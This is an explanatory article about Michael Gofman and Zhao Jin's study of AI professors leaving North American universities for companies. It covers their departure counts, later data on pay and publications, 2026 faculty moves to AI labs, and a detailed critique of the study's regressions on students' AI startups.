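# Michael Gofman on the AI brain drain from universities to big technology firms

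## Who Michael Gofman is and what he has argued

The AI brain drain is the movement of professors of artificial intelligence (AI) from universities to companies, including ones they start themselves. Economists normally use "brain drain" for the emigration of skilled workers, but here it refers to a change of employer. Michael Gofman, a finance economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his former doctoral student Zhao Jin counted these departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They then looked at the companies that students of those universities later started. Where more AI professors had left, students later started fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. Gofman has used this finding to argue publicly that companies that hire professors take teachers away from the next generation of founders, which may slow economic growth.

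### Career and funding

Gofman moved to Israel from Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, at 16. He earned master's degrees in economics and finance at Tel Aviv University, then an MBA and a doctorate in finance at the University of Chicago. He was a doctoral student there when the 2008 financial crisis began, and he told The Jerusalem Post that he was surprised to see some of the world's best professors, including Nobel laureates, caught unprepared.

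Much of his work since then concerns systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads to others connected to it. He uses networks to model financial markets in which dealers trade directly with one another instead of through an exchange, and he studies how shocks travel along supply chains. His Hebrew University Business School profile, *Dr. Michael Gofman*, lists earlier posts as an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Rochester. He did the brain drain research at Rochester, where he also taught a course on AI and business.

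The Sloan Foundation (2020) gave $50,000 for the study, and the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, supported Jin. Gofman has since co-founded the Jerusalem Research Center for AI in Organizations at the Hebrew University, which works on helping companies, governments and nonprofits adopt AI safely and efficiently. Google, which hired more of the professors in his study than any other company, provided seed funding for the centre, and Gofman is seeking further corporate sponsors. Google does not appear to have supported the study itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) acknowledged only the two foundation grants and free access to a startup database, and declared no conflicts of interest.

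### Why companies wanted AI professors

The hiring followed the development of deep learning, which uses neural networks with very many layers. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple computing units. Training it means adjusting the strength of the connections between units until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples.

In *The AI brain drain*, an essay for Rochester's business school, Gofman (2021) dated the turning point to the 2012 ImageNet Challenge, an annual contest in which programs classify and detect the objects in a large collection of images. The winning team trained a neural network on a great deal of data using graphics processing units, chips until then used mostly for video games. Its error rate was far lower than the runner-up's. Companies soon saw uses for the method in products from voice recognition to self-driving cars, but few people understood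 it well, and many of those who did were professors.

Universities had little to offer AI researchers to make them stay. According to Gofman and Jin, companies could offer far higher pay, more computing power, larger data sets and the chance to put research into widely used products. Google and Facebook hired Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, to lead their AI laboratories. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016. Companies now also compete for new PhDs, with salaries in the high six figures and even seven figures, Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*.

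Many of the professors who left gave up tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. An assistant professor usually works for several years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, and normally has to leave if it is denied. Gofman and Jin separate tenured professors (associate and full) from untenured ones (assistant) because an assistant professor who joins a company may have had no choice, while a tenured professor almost certainly preferred the company.

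### From departures to growth

Gofman began noticing news articles about departing professors around 2017. It occurred to him, he wrote in the Rochester essay, that "less fundamental knowledge would be transferred to students and colleagues". He went on to argue that when professors leave, students at their universities learn less about the most advanced methods. Fewer of those students then start AI companies, and those who start one attract less investment. Since new companies are an important source of innovation, he argued, the economy eventually grows more slowly than it could have.

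Gofman himself questioned whether students who learn less about AI will found fewer companies. Sergey Brin and Larry Page studied AI at a university before they founded Google, but Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg dropped out of college. In 2004 the economist Edward Lazear argued that entrepreneurs need a balanced set of skills more than mastery of any one. On that view, a founder who knows little about neural networks can raise money and hire people who know a lot. Free software and online courses ought to make a missing professor matter even less. If all this held for AI, professors' departures would not affect students' startups, so Gofman and Jin treat the fall in startups as evidence that founders need deep knowledge of their own. They inferred what students learned from which departures hurt startups most, without observing it directly, so their conclusion depends on how well they rule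 out other explanations.

Gofman's claims about growth go further than the study does. He wrote that unless the few experts pass on what they know, the economy "will be hamstrung, stuck on a suboptimal growth rate". He was more careful about the balance of gains and losses, writing that departures "might create more immediate innovations" while society overall could be "sacrificing long-term gains in growth" for short-term benefits. In this passage, society gets the early innovations and also loses the later growth, and he did not write that the hiring firms take all the gains while everyone else bears the loss.

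In the essay, Gofman listed the effect on growth among the questions raised by the first draft of the study, and he promised to answer some of them in the next draft. The growth question was still open in his July 2022 manuscript with Jin. They suggest there that a scarcity of AI expertise can slow technical progress and increase inequality, but they estimate neither effect. At the end, they leave the short-term economic benefits of the brain drain and its long-term effects on welfare to future research.

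The growth claim therefore combines a measured result, that students founded fewer and less well-funded startups, with a general premise that startups drive growth. Whether society loses on balance also depends on what the professors achieved after they left. Some built research groups whose work reached many users, and others founded companies. Gofman and Jin report how much money the professors' companies raised, but they do not weigh the value of the professors' later work against the loss of students' startups.

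### Press coverage and influence

The *New York Times* reported on the study on 6 September 2019, before it had gone through peer review, under the headline *When the A.I. Professor Leaves, Students Suffer, Study Says* (Metz, 2019). Metz described it as the first study of its kind and reported that the migration "has hurt the post-college prospects of students". That wording is broader than the finding, because Gofman and Jin studied students who founded companies, a small minority of graduates. Their data do not cover the careers of those who took ordinary jobs. A student who learned less AI might still have found a well-paid job, particularly while companies were short of people with any training in the field.

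According to Gofman's essay, the US National Security Commission on AI, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security featured the work in reports, and Stanford University included his brain drain measure in its 2021 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI.

### Big technology firms

Gofman has claimed that "poaching" of AI professors by big technology firms can harm entrepreneurship, because less knowledge passes from professors to students. This claim is narrower than the phrase "brain drain to big tech" might suggest, and it appears in one sentence of the 2022 manuscript's review of earlier research.

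Gofman and Jin place that sentence in an existing dispute. On one side, Tania Babina and Sabrina Howell found that corporate research leads employees to leave and start companies, and Jin found in separate work that the hope of being funded or bought by a technology giant encourages founders. On the other, Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that the big platforms create a "kill zone" around their business in which investors will not fund newcomers. The brain drain is a different kind of harm because a company can cause it without buying or competing with a startup.

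In August 2021, Gofman set out the dispute at greater length in "The New Challenges of Assessing Big Tech's Impact", an article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy. Congress was then considering five bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. One of them, the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, would have required such companies to prove that an acquisition did not reduce competition. Venture capitalists objected that many founders start companies hoping to sell them to these buyers.

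Gofman gave that objection some support by citing Jin's study of Amazon's search for a second headquarters. In January 2018 Amazon named 19 candidate cities. Startups resembling those Amazon had bought then became more likely to form in these cities, and after Amazon announced the two winners in November, the increase reversed in the 17 others. Other startups showed no such pattern. The effect was also stronger among startups that did not compete with Amazon. Gofman concluded that the bill would reduce the number of new startups. The evidence, as he describes it, better supports the claim that founders want to be near a possible buyer, because founders who would have started a company anyway and merely chose a different city would produce much the same pattern.

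He then addressed opposing evidence from Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, who found that in the three years after a major acquisition by Google or Facebook, venture investment in similar startups fell by 40 percent relative to the software sector, and the number of deals fell by 43 percent. Gofman reconciled the two results by distinguishing startups whose products complement the large company's business from those whose products could replace it. The prospect of becoming the first acquisition in a new area attracts founders. Once the large company has bought one startup there, later entrants look like rivals to something it already owns, and investors hold back.

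He was similarly cautious about "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a competitor to shut it down. Researchers had documented them among drug makers, but the Israeli competition authority examined 21 purchases by the five largest technology companies and found no killer acquisitions. Gofman noted that even a buyer that closes a product may do so only because further development would cost more than it was worth.

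Gofman discusses the AI professors near the end of the article. Of the 211 who had left fully or partly, 65 went to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook or Apple. He wrote that no single firm is likely to "internalize the negative effect of its poaching behavior" on the founding of startups. A company that hires a professor pays the salary but doesn't bear the loss of startups that the professor's future students would have founded, so it has little reason to take that loss into account. Gofman added that the harm may be unintentional and may occur many years before the startups would have formed, which makes it hard for regulators to predict or measure. He proposed no limit on hiring professors. He was ambivalent about breaking up the largest companies, which could solve some competition problems but also discourage startups whose products complement those of the large firms.

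This reasoning does not depend on a company's size. A small firm that hires a professor has no more reason than Google to consider the lost startups. Gofman describes AI expertise as scarce and held by a small group "scattered across academia and industry". He does not claim in the essay, the article or the manuscript that a few companies have come to hold most of the world's AI expertise. His figures from 2021 would be weak evidence for that claim, since the five companies hired 31 percent of the departing professors, while close to 90 of the 211, or more than 40 percent, had founded startups.

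### How the study changed

Gofman and Jin revised their data considerably between the first press coverage and publication, and figures from different versions still circulate side by side.

| Version | Professors who left | Students' AI startups | Founders | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, reported by Metz | 153 full departures and 68 dual appointments | – | – | – |
| June 2021, described by Gofman | 211 | 177 | 363 | 69 |
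| July 2022 manuscript by Gofman and Jin | 211 (141 full departures and 70 dual appointments) | 432 | 504 | 84 |
| *Journal of Finance*, February 2024 | no count in the abstract | no count in the abstract | no count in the abstract | no count in the abstract |

A professor with a dual appointment works for a company and keeps a university post. The total number of professors fell by ten after 2019 and then held steady, but the number who had founded startups dropped from "close to 90" in the 2021 essay to 62 in the manuscript a year later. The sample of student startups more than doubled over the same year. Gofman wrote in 2021 that departures had harmed startups by undergraduates as well as by master's and PhD students, but in the 2022 manuscript the estimate for undergraduates is no longer statistically significant.

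The central finding stayed the same through revision and peer review. The abstract of the published article, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), matches that of the July 2022 manuscript almost word for word. It covers the same years, identifies the same groups of professors whose departure matters, and gives the loss of founders' AI knowledge as the "most consistent explanation". It makes no claim about economic growth or the concentration of expertise in large firms.

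## Counts of departing professors and their new employers

Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures of AI professors from universities to companies. They used LinkedIn job histories because no public register lists these moves. Later studies follow tens of thousands of researchers but mix professors with graduate students and others, so this count is still the closest match to Gofman's argument.

### How the count worked

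To find professors, Gofman and Jin searched Google for LinkedIn profiles, combining the word "Professor" with terms such as "Machine Learning" or "Computer Vision". They also looked up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or sat on committees for three large AI conferences between 2008 and 2018. The two searches produced 14,532 profiles, many of them for adjunct, clinical or research professors. After they removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, 4,086 remained.

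They then checked each profile for a move to a company. They counted a move as a full departure if the professor had left the university job and as a dual appointment if the professor had kept it. They used the start date of the company job as the date of the move.

To calculate the departure rate, they also needed the number of AI professors at each university, which they took from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. The average university in the sample had seven AI professors in a given year. They divided each year's departures by the number of AI professors that year and averaged the result over three or six years, partly because a professor may take a leave of absence before officially leaving, which makes the exact year of departure hard to determine. The six-year rate averaged about 1 percent a year and was zero for at least half of the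 observations.

To see how many professors their LinkedIn sample had missed, they compared it with the AI faculty listed on four universities' websites. The sample contained 29 of 37 eligible professors at Stanford, 30 of 43 at MIT, 20 of 31 at the University of Texas at Austin and 16 of 22 at the University of California, San Diego, or about 71 percent overall. Most of the missing professors had no LinkedIn profile.

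Missing LinkedIn profiles make the departure rate too low, because professors who left but have no profile are not counted as departures, though they are still counted in the CSRankings total. If the search missed leavers as often as it missed the professors in the check, the true number of departures would be nearer 300 than 211. But the check used professors whom the universities still listed, most of whom had stayed, so it doesn't show how often the search missed leavers. People who work for companies may be more likely to keep a LinkedIn profile, in which case the search missed fewer of them.

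Missing a single departure can matter a good deal at a small department. With six AI professors, it lowers that year's rate from 17 percent to zero, and the six-year average from almost 3 percent, well above the sample's average, to zero. The rate could also be too high, because CSRankings identifies AI professors by their publications. Someone who left but had published little in the venues it tracks could count as a departure without ever having counted as faculty.

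### Who left

Gofman and Jin found one departure in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018. Of the 211 professors who departed, 141 left their universities completely, and 91 worked on deep learning. Failure to get tenure can't explain most of the moves, because 143 of the 211 had tenure.

Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors, 16, all of them tenured. The University of Washington lost 12 and the University of California, Berkeley, 11. These three universities account for 18 percent of the total.

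The professors who left also accounted for a growing share of their universities' citations. For each university that lost someone in a given year, Gofman and Jin divided the departing professors' citations by those of all its professors in the LinkedIn sample. The average share was around 5 percent between 2005 and 2011 and almost 19 percent in 2018. Part of the increase may reflect more departures per university, since the 40 departures in 2018 came from 21 universities. The average excludes universities that lost nobody and includes professors with dual appointments, whose universities had not entirely lost their expertise.

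### Which companies hired them

Large technology firms hired many of these professors, though well under half of them. The table groups the destinations that Gofman and Jin recorded.

| Destination | Professors | Share of the 149 who joined existing companies | Share of all 211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 22 | 15% | 10% |
| Amazon | 16 | 11% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 12 | 8% | 6% |
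| Facebook | 8 | 5% | 4% |
| Other publicly traded companies | 36 | 24% | 17% |
| Other companies, not named | 55 | 37% | 26% |
| Their own startups | 62 | – | 29% |

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook together hired 58 professors, who made up 39 percent of those who joined existing companies but only 27 percent of everyone who left. A slightly larger number founded startups. Other publicly traded employers included NVIDIA with seven professors, Uber with six, and banks such as Goldman Sachs and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin with one each. Because Gofman and Jin name only publicly traded employers, their list can't show whether a few private AI laboratories hired many of the remaining 55.

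Even a much higher share would not show that expertise had become concentrated, because a count of hires covers arrivals over several years, while concentration depends on what share of all experts work at a company at one time. Measuring concentration would require counting the experts everywhere else, including those who joined companies straight from a PhD or learned the field on the job. It would also require weighting experts, since a pioneer of deep learning and a newly appointed assistant professor each count as one departure.

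People also leave the companies that hire them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the startup Thinking Machines, Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and days later she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. A tally of hires would count such researchers once for each employer. It can also miss expertise that a large firm acquires by buying a startup. Companies bought a fifth of the professors' startups in Gofman and Jin's data, on average three and a half years after founding.

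Microsoft also shares some of its knowledge with outside researchers. Between 2014 and 2019, university researchers co-authored 78 percent of the company's 17,405 publications, according to figures that *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025) takes from earlier work by Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall. But universities or other partners co-owned only 0.2 percent of the patents Microsoft obtained in those years.

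*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that a few AI companies increasingly influence research, as measured by citations, even though the share of papers with industry funding has fallen slightly since 2020. Citations are evidence of whose work other researchers use, and a company could gain this influence without employing a larger share of the experts.

### Pay and moves among 42,000 researchers

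Gofman and Jin gave higher pay as a main reason for leaving, but they had no systematic data on what the professors earned. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) measured earnings by matching researchers' publications to confidential US Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. They followed 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021, counting someone as an AI researcher if they had published more in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field.

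Unlike publication data, the job records still cover researchers who stop publishing after they join a company. But the records don't identify professors. In this study, "academia" means anyone whose main job is at a college or university, including PhD students and adjuncts, and "industry" means every employer outside higher education.

By 2019, 68 percent of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. The number of academic AI researchers in the data rose from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. Much of the change in shares therefore came from the number of AI researchers growing faster at companies than at universities.

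The pay gap between industry and academia is widest at the top. In 2015 dollars, the earnings needed to be in the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. In academia, they rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. The gap in average pay was smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages are low partly because they include students and adjuncts.

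These figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, and they end before the largest recent offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

Young researchers leave most often. The share of researchers under 40 moving from academia to industry each year rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021, while the share among those aged 40 or over rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent. The older group probably contains most of the tenured professors, and its rate is close to the average of about 1 percent that Gofman and Jin found by a quite different method. Many of the younger movers must be new PhDs taking a first job, which isn't a brain drain of professors in Gofman's sense.

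Akcigit and colleagues also found that young researchers increasingly went to incumbents, which they define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Around 2017, about 2.6 percent of young academic researchers moved to incumbents each year, and the same share moved to other firms. By 2021 the rate for incumbents had risen to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other firms was unchanged. The rise coincided with the publication of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Transformers worked best with large amounts of data and computing power, which big firms already had.

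This is evidence of a shift toward large, established employers, but the category fits "big tech" poorly. It can include a bank or a hospital chain, and it would exclude Facebook, founded in 2004, in every year of the data. Some of the increase after 2017 may come from Google reaching the minimum age, since it was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018.

About 70 percent of the researchers who moved were still in industry five years later, so at most 30 percent had returned to academia. The study doesn't report how many of them were professors.

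### Papers and patents after the move

To find out how moving to industry changes a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with researchers who stayed in their jobs. Before the moves, the output of the two groups followed similar trends.

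Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and the chance that they published anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. They obtained 530 percent more patents, but from a base of only 0.06 per person per year, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra patent every three years, against a loss of more than one paper a year. Their earnings rose 63 percent more than those of people who moved between universities. The comparison covers only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so it leaves out those who soon went back.

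*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), by Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, reports a similar result from different data. They matched about 150,000 authors at 89 computer science conferences to online career profiles. Five years after moving to one of six large technology firms, researchers published 57 percent fewer papers, and 46 percent fewer AI papers, than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, but caution that researchers may publish unusually heavily just before they move, which would exaggerate the later fall. The researchers who joined these firms also produced more of the most highly cited AI papers, so the loss is clearer in the number of papers than in their influence.

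### Where new PhDs go

Miserocchi and colleagues name their six firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM), so their figures are a more direct test of the concentration claim. The share of PhD graduates working for one of the six three years after finishing rose from 5 percent for those who finished in 2005 to 11 percent for those who finished in 2020. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26 to 15 percent.

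The six firms' share doubled partly because the share of PhDs going into industry rose from 39 to 53 percent. Among those in industry, the share at the six firms rose from about 13 to 21 percent, so about four in five still worked elsewhere. These figures cover all of computer science, and the six firms' share could be higher in AI alone.

There is good evidence that these firms seek out AI researchers in particular. Miserocchi and colleagues studied 18,000 first-time submitters to a leading AI conference, where papers with similar ratings may be accepted or rejected depending on the editor. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar careers and referee scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral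 researchers, which suggests that companies often recruit people before they could become professors.

A 2025 paper by Roman Jurowetzki and three co-authors also suggests that young, successful researchers are especially likely to leave for industry. According to Schneier on Security, the paper's model, based on nearly seven million papers, estimated that highly cited researchers roughly five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave within a year as those with ten years' experience and average citations. This ratio doesn't show how many people in either group moved. An earlier version of the research traced over 60,000 computer science researchers and found that 8 percent had moved from academia to industry, as *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* notes.

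Stanford's AI Index shows an even larger change for AI PhDs alone than Miserocchi and colleagues found across computer science. In 2011, 40.9 percent of new graduates went to industry and 41.6 percent to academia. By 2022, 70.7 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

### Departures in 2026

Only journalists' counts and lists of names cover the most recent departures. The Atlantic's rough count was more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, 爱范儿 reported in July 2026. For comparison, the 84 universities in Gofman and Jin's sample together had about 600 AI professors in an average year. Because The Atlantic counted people who work at the companies now, its number is closer to a measure of concentration than of hiring. It includes people who left their universities years ago,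 and not everyone counted was a professor of AI.

The Information named several computer scientists who had left that year, according to 张雅琦's summary of its report in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on leave in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply during the year. Jelani Nelson, who led Berkeley's computer science division, also joined Anthropic in July, according to 新智元.

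The companies now recruit well beyond computer science. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that the economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had joined Anthropic, while Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had joined Google. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced he was joining OpenAI minutes after winning the most prestigious award in his field. Gofman and Jin searched for AI terms and AI conference reviewers, so their method would probably miss most of these people.

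It would also have trouble classifying them, because all four were on leave from their universities. A leave can later become permanent. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) noted that Ben Levinstein, a tenured philosopher at Illinois, was on leave at Anthropic before he decided to give up his university post. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI laboratories. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) named Jones and Andrew Hall as two of her professors who would be away this year.

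Before ChatGPT, many corporate laboratories let established academics keep a part-time university post. Some professors see no change since then, while others say such arrangements have become rarer, Fortune reported in *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). The earnings records can't resolve the dispute because they end in 2021. The share of academic AI researchers who also held a job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Both figures leave out most consulting income.

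The leading employers have changed since Gofman and Jin's count. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hired the most professors between 2004 and 2018, but none of the professors named in these 2026 reports went to Amazon or Microsoft. Many went to Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018.

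## The statistical study of students' AI startups

Gofman and Jin tested whether professors' departures hurt students' startups by comparing each university with itself over time. If so, a university that loses AI professors should produce fewer AI founders than usual among students who graduate over the next few years, and those founders should raise less money.

### How the comparison works

The study's founders and startups come from Crunchbase, a database of young companies that includes many without venture capital. A startup counted as an AI company if it had at least one of a dozen keywords, such as "machine learning", "robotics" or "computer vision". The sample contains 504 people who finished their highest degree at one of 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then started an AI company. A comparison group of 1,531 graduates founded other information technology (IT) companies.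 Each of the 84 universities had at least one AI founder among its 2004–2009 graduates.

With nine graduating classes at each university, there are 756 observations. The average class produced 0.667 AI founders, and at least half the classes produced none. The main regression is

ln(1 + Fᵤₜ) = θᵤ + αₜ + βDᵤₜ + φRᵤₜ + εᵤₜ

- Fᵤₜ is the number of AI founders who graduated from university u in year t. Gofman and Jin added 1 because zero has no logarithm.
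- Dᵤₜ is the departure rate in the years before graduation, and β is its estimated effect. A negative β means that higher departure rates go with fewer founders.
- θᵤ is a constant for each university, known as a fixed effect. It removes lasting differences, such as being close to Silicon Valley.
- αₜ is a constant for each graduating year. Founders started their companies 2.4 years after graduating on average, so the class of 2018 had less time to found any than the class of 2010.
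- Rᵤₜ is the computer science department's ranking that year, and εᵤₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Gofman and Jin first averaged professors' departures over the six years before students graduated, then split them into early departures (four to six years before) and late ones (one to three years before). Most students had not yet enrolled when the early departures happened, so they could not learn from the professors who left. Early departures should therefore hurt startups more if the harm comes from lost teaching, while late departures should hurt them more if professors take their current students with them.

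The split fits a four-year bachelor's degree best. A PhD often takes five years or more, so an early departure may be that of the student's own adviser. A master's degree takes one or two years, so many late departures also came before the student arrived.

Because of the timing, the study also provides little evidence about the largest wave of departures. For the classes of 2010–2018, early departures all took place between 2004 and 2014. The regressions exclude the departures of 2018 and count those of 2017 only for the class of 2018.

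### Fewer founders and less funding

The table gives the estimates of β from the July 2022 manuscript, with standard errors in parentheses. A standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Departures | AI founders | Funding of AI startups | Other IT founders | Funding of other IT startups |
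|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured, early | −3.90 (1.07) | −18.92 (5.82) | −3.00 (2.39) | 0.23 (4.84) |
| Tenured, late | −0.82 (0.58) | −7.90 (3.60) | −0.14 (1.25) | 5.02 (3.39) |
| Untenured, early | 0.16 (1.85) | 13.80 (20.66) | 1.23 (1.65) | −9.87 (6.50) |
| Untenured, late | −2.81 (2.19) | 24.45 (20.43) | −4.15 (2.80) | 1.75 (13.91) |

Early departures of tenured professors have the clearest effect. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in their rate, or 0.012, is associated with a fall of nearly 5 percent in one plus the number of AI founders. The manuscript also reports a 5 percent fall for tenured departures over all six years, but that figure uses a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard deviation in the manuscript's summary table is 0.015, which makes the fall about 4 percent.

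The funding regression uses the logarithm of a startup's early-stage funding, with fixed effects for the founder's university, the startup's city and the year of founding, and controls for the founders' education. An increase of one standard deviation in early tenured departures is associated with 20 percent less funding, or $1.66 million less for a startup with the average funding of $8.32 million. This estimate is based on only 238 founder-startup pairs.

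Late tenured departures are also associated with significantly less funding. The drop is 17 percent in the manuscript's text and nearly 19 percent based on the coefficient in its table, although Gofman and Jin call the effect insignificant in the introduction. They suggest that the effect of late departures comes from master's students who enrolled after the professor had gone. When they left those students out, the estimate grew in size from −7.9 to −11.1 but was no longer significant, because only 138 pairs remained and the uncertainty more than doubled. The funding results therefore don't show that students who overlapped with a professor were unharmed.

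The effect on the number of founders comes mainly from departures of deep-learning professors and departures from leading departments. The estimate is −9.1 for deep-learning professors and a statistically insignificant −1.5 for other AI professors. Departures of tenured professors had a strong effect at universities with a top-10 computer science department and almost none elsewhere.

Departures of deep-learning professors significantly reduced the number of founders with master's degrees and PhDs, but not the number with only a bachelor's degree. However, the difference between the estimates for bachelor's degrees (−2.5) and PhDs (−5.8) could easily be due to chance, since each has a standard error of about 2. Each of these two groups makes up 26 percent of the founders in the sample.

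### How large the effect is

If one tenured professor leaves a department of 28 AI professors, the departure rate for that year is 1/28, and the three-year average is 0.012, about one standard deviation. The predicted loss of funding is 1 − e^(−18.92 × 0.012), or 20 percent. In a department of seven, the average size in the sample, the three-year average is 0.048 and the predicted loss is 59 percent.

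The direction of the funding effect is more believable than its size. It is hard to believe that losing one professor in seven would by itself more than halve the funding of AI startups from three successive graduating classes. Extrapolating from the formula does not fully explain the large figure, because funding was still about 47 percent lower when Gofman and Jin replaced the rate with an indicator of whether any tenured professor had left early. Small samples can exaggerate estimates, and departures may coincide with other problems in a university's AI research.

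The 5 percent fall in founders is measured on one plus the number of founders, not on the number itself. At the average of 0.667 founders, the fall is 5 percent of 1.667, or about 0.08 founders, which is about an eighth of the average.

Even that conversion is rough, because going from no founders to one raises ln(1 + F) by 0.69, while going from one to two raises it by 0.41, and the extra weight on the first founder depends on the arbitrary choice to add 1. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) proved that when a treatment changes how often an outcome is zero, researchers can get an effect of any size from such a regression by changing the outcome's units. They concluded that researchers should not interpret these effects as percentages.

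Gofman and Jin checked their result with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function similar to the logarithm that is defined at zero. The estimate for early tenured departures changed from −3.9 to −5.0 on the same data. Chen and Roth's criticism applies to this function too. A common alternative is Poisson regression, which allows zeros and estimates the percentage change in the average. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, re-estimated results from six finance papers and found that the two methods gave opposite signs in three of them. The manuscript contains no Poisson estimates. The funding regression avoids the problem by including only startups that raised a known amount, so it can't detect an effect on whether a startup raises money at all.

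### Local shocks

Something else at the university or in its city might have both driven professors away and reduced startups. Gofman and Jin's main test for this is whether founders of other IT companies suffered too. The test is convincing for funding, where early tenured departures have a large effect on AI startups and almost none on the others. It is less convincing for the number of founders. The estimate for other IT founders is not statistically significant, but it is not small either, at −3.0 compared with −3.9 for AI founders. Relative to the averages, these are declines of about 5 and 12 percent, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

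Gofman and Jin also note that 87 percent of AI founders started their companies outside the city where they had studied, so a local economic slump is unlikely to explain the result. They add that departures affected these founders more than those who stayed. This holds when all departures over six years are counted, but early departures of tenured professors significantly reduced both groups. Because founders who stay are rare, the same conversion gives a fall of about a third for them and 9 percent for the others.

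Both tests would miss a change that affected only AI at one university. For example, a university might cut support for its AI laboratory, which would prompt professors to leave and also weaken students' training. Or companies might recruit from AI groups when those groups are most successful, and the number of founders would then have fallen even without the departures. Gofman and Jin acknowledge that they can't assign departures at random. Better pay, data and computing power explain why professors left universities in general, but not why they left a particular university in a particular year.

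### Weaker applicants

Gofman and Jin tested whether good students avoid a university that has just lost AI professors. They collected the names of 424 AI PhD students who had won prestigious fellowships, such as those from the National Science Foundation and Google, within about two years of enrolling. Universities that lost professors did not go on to enrol significantly fewer of these students.

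This is good evidence that the universities could still attract the very best PhD students, but it doesn't cover master's students, who make up 34 percent of the founders and can more easily choose a different programme. It also wouldn't show whether students who already wanted to start a company had gone elsewhere.

### Students who follow professors

Professors might hire their former students, who would then have less reason to found companies. Gofman and Jin answer that such hiring should make late departures more harmful, but they found a stronger effect for early ones. They also looked at how much money professors' own startups raised, since those that raised more could have hired more students. The amount raised had no significant effect on how many students became founders, and controlling for it barely changed the estimate for early tenured departures.

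These tests make it unlikely that hiring by professors' startups explains the result. They are less informative about professors who joined large companies, because Gofman and Jin have no data on where the students went to work. A PhD student whose adviser left early could have joined the adviser's new employer after graduating.

### Lost investor contacts

Students might also lose introductions to investors when a professor leaves. Gofman and Jin reason that professors mostly know local investors, so this loss should hurt founders who stay in the city most. They cite the weaker effect on those founders as evidence against this explanation, but the conversion above shows that this evidence doesn't hold for early tenured departures. A well-known professor may also know investors across the country.

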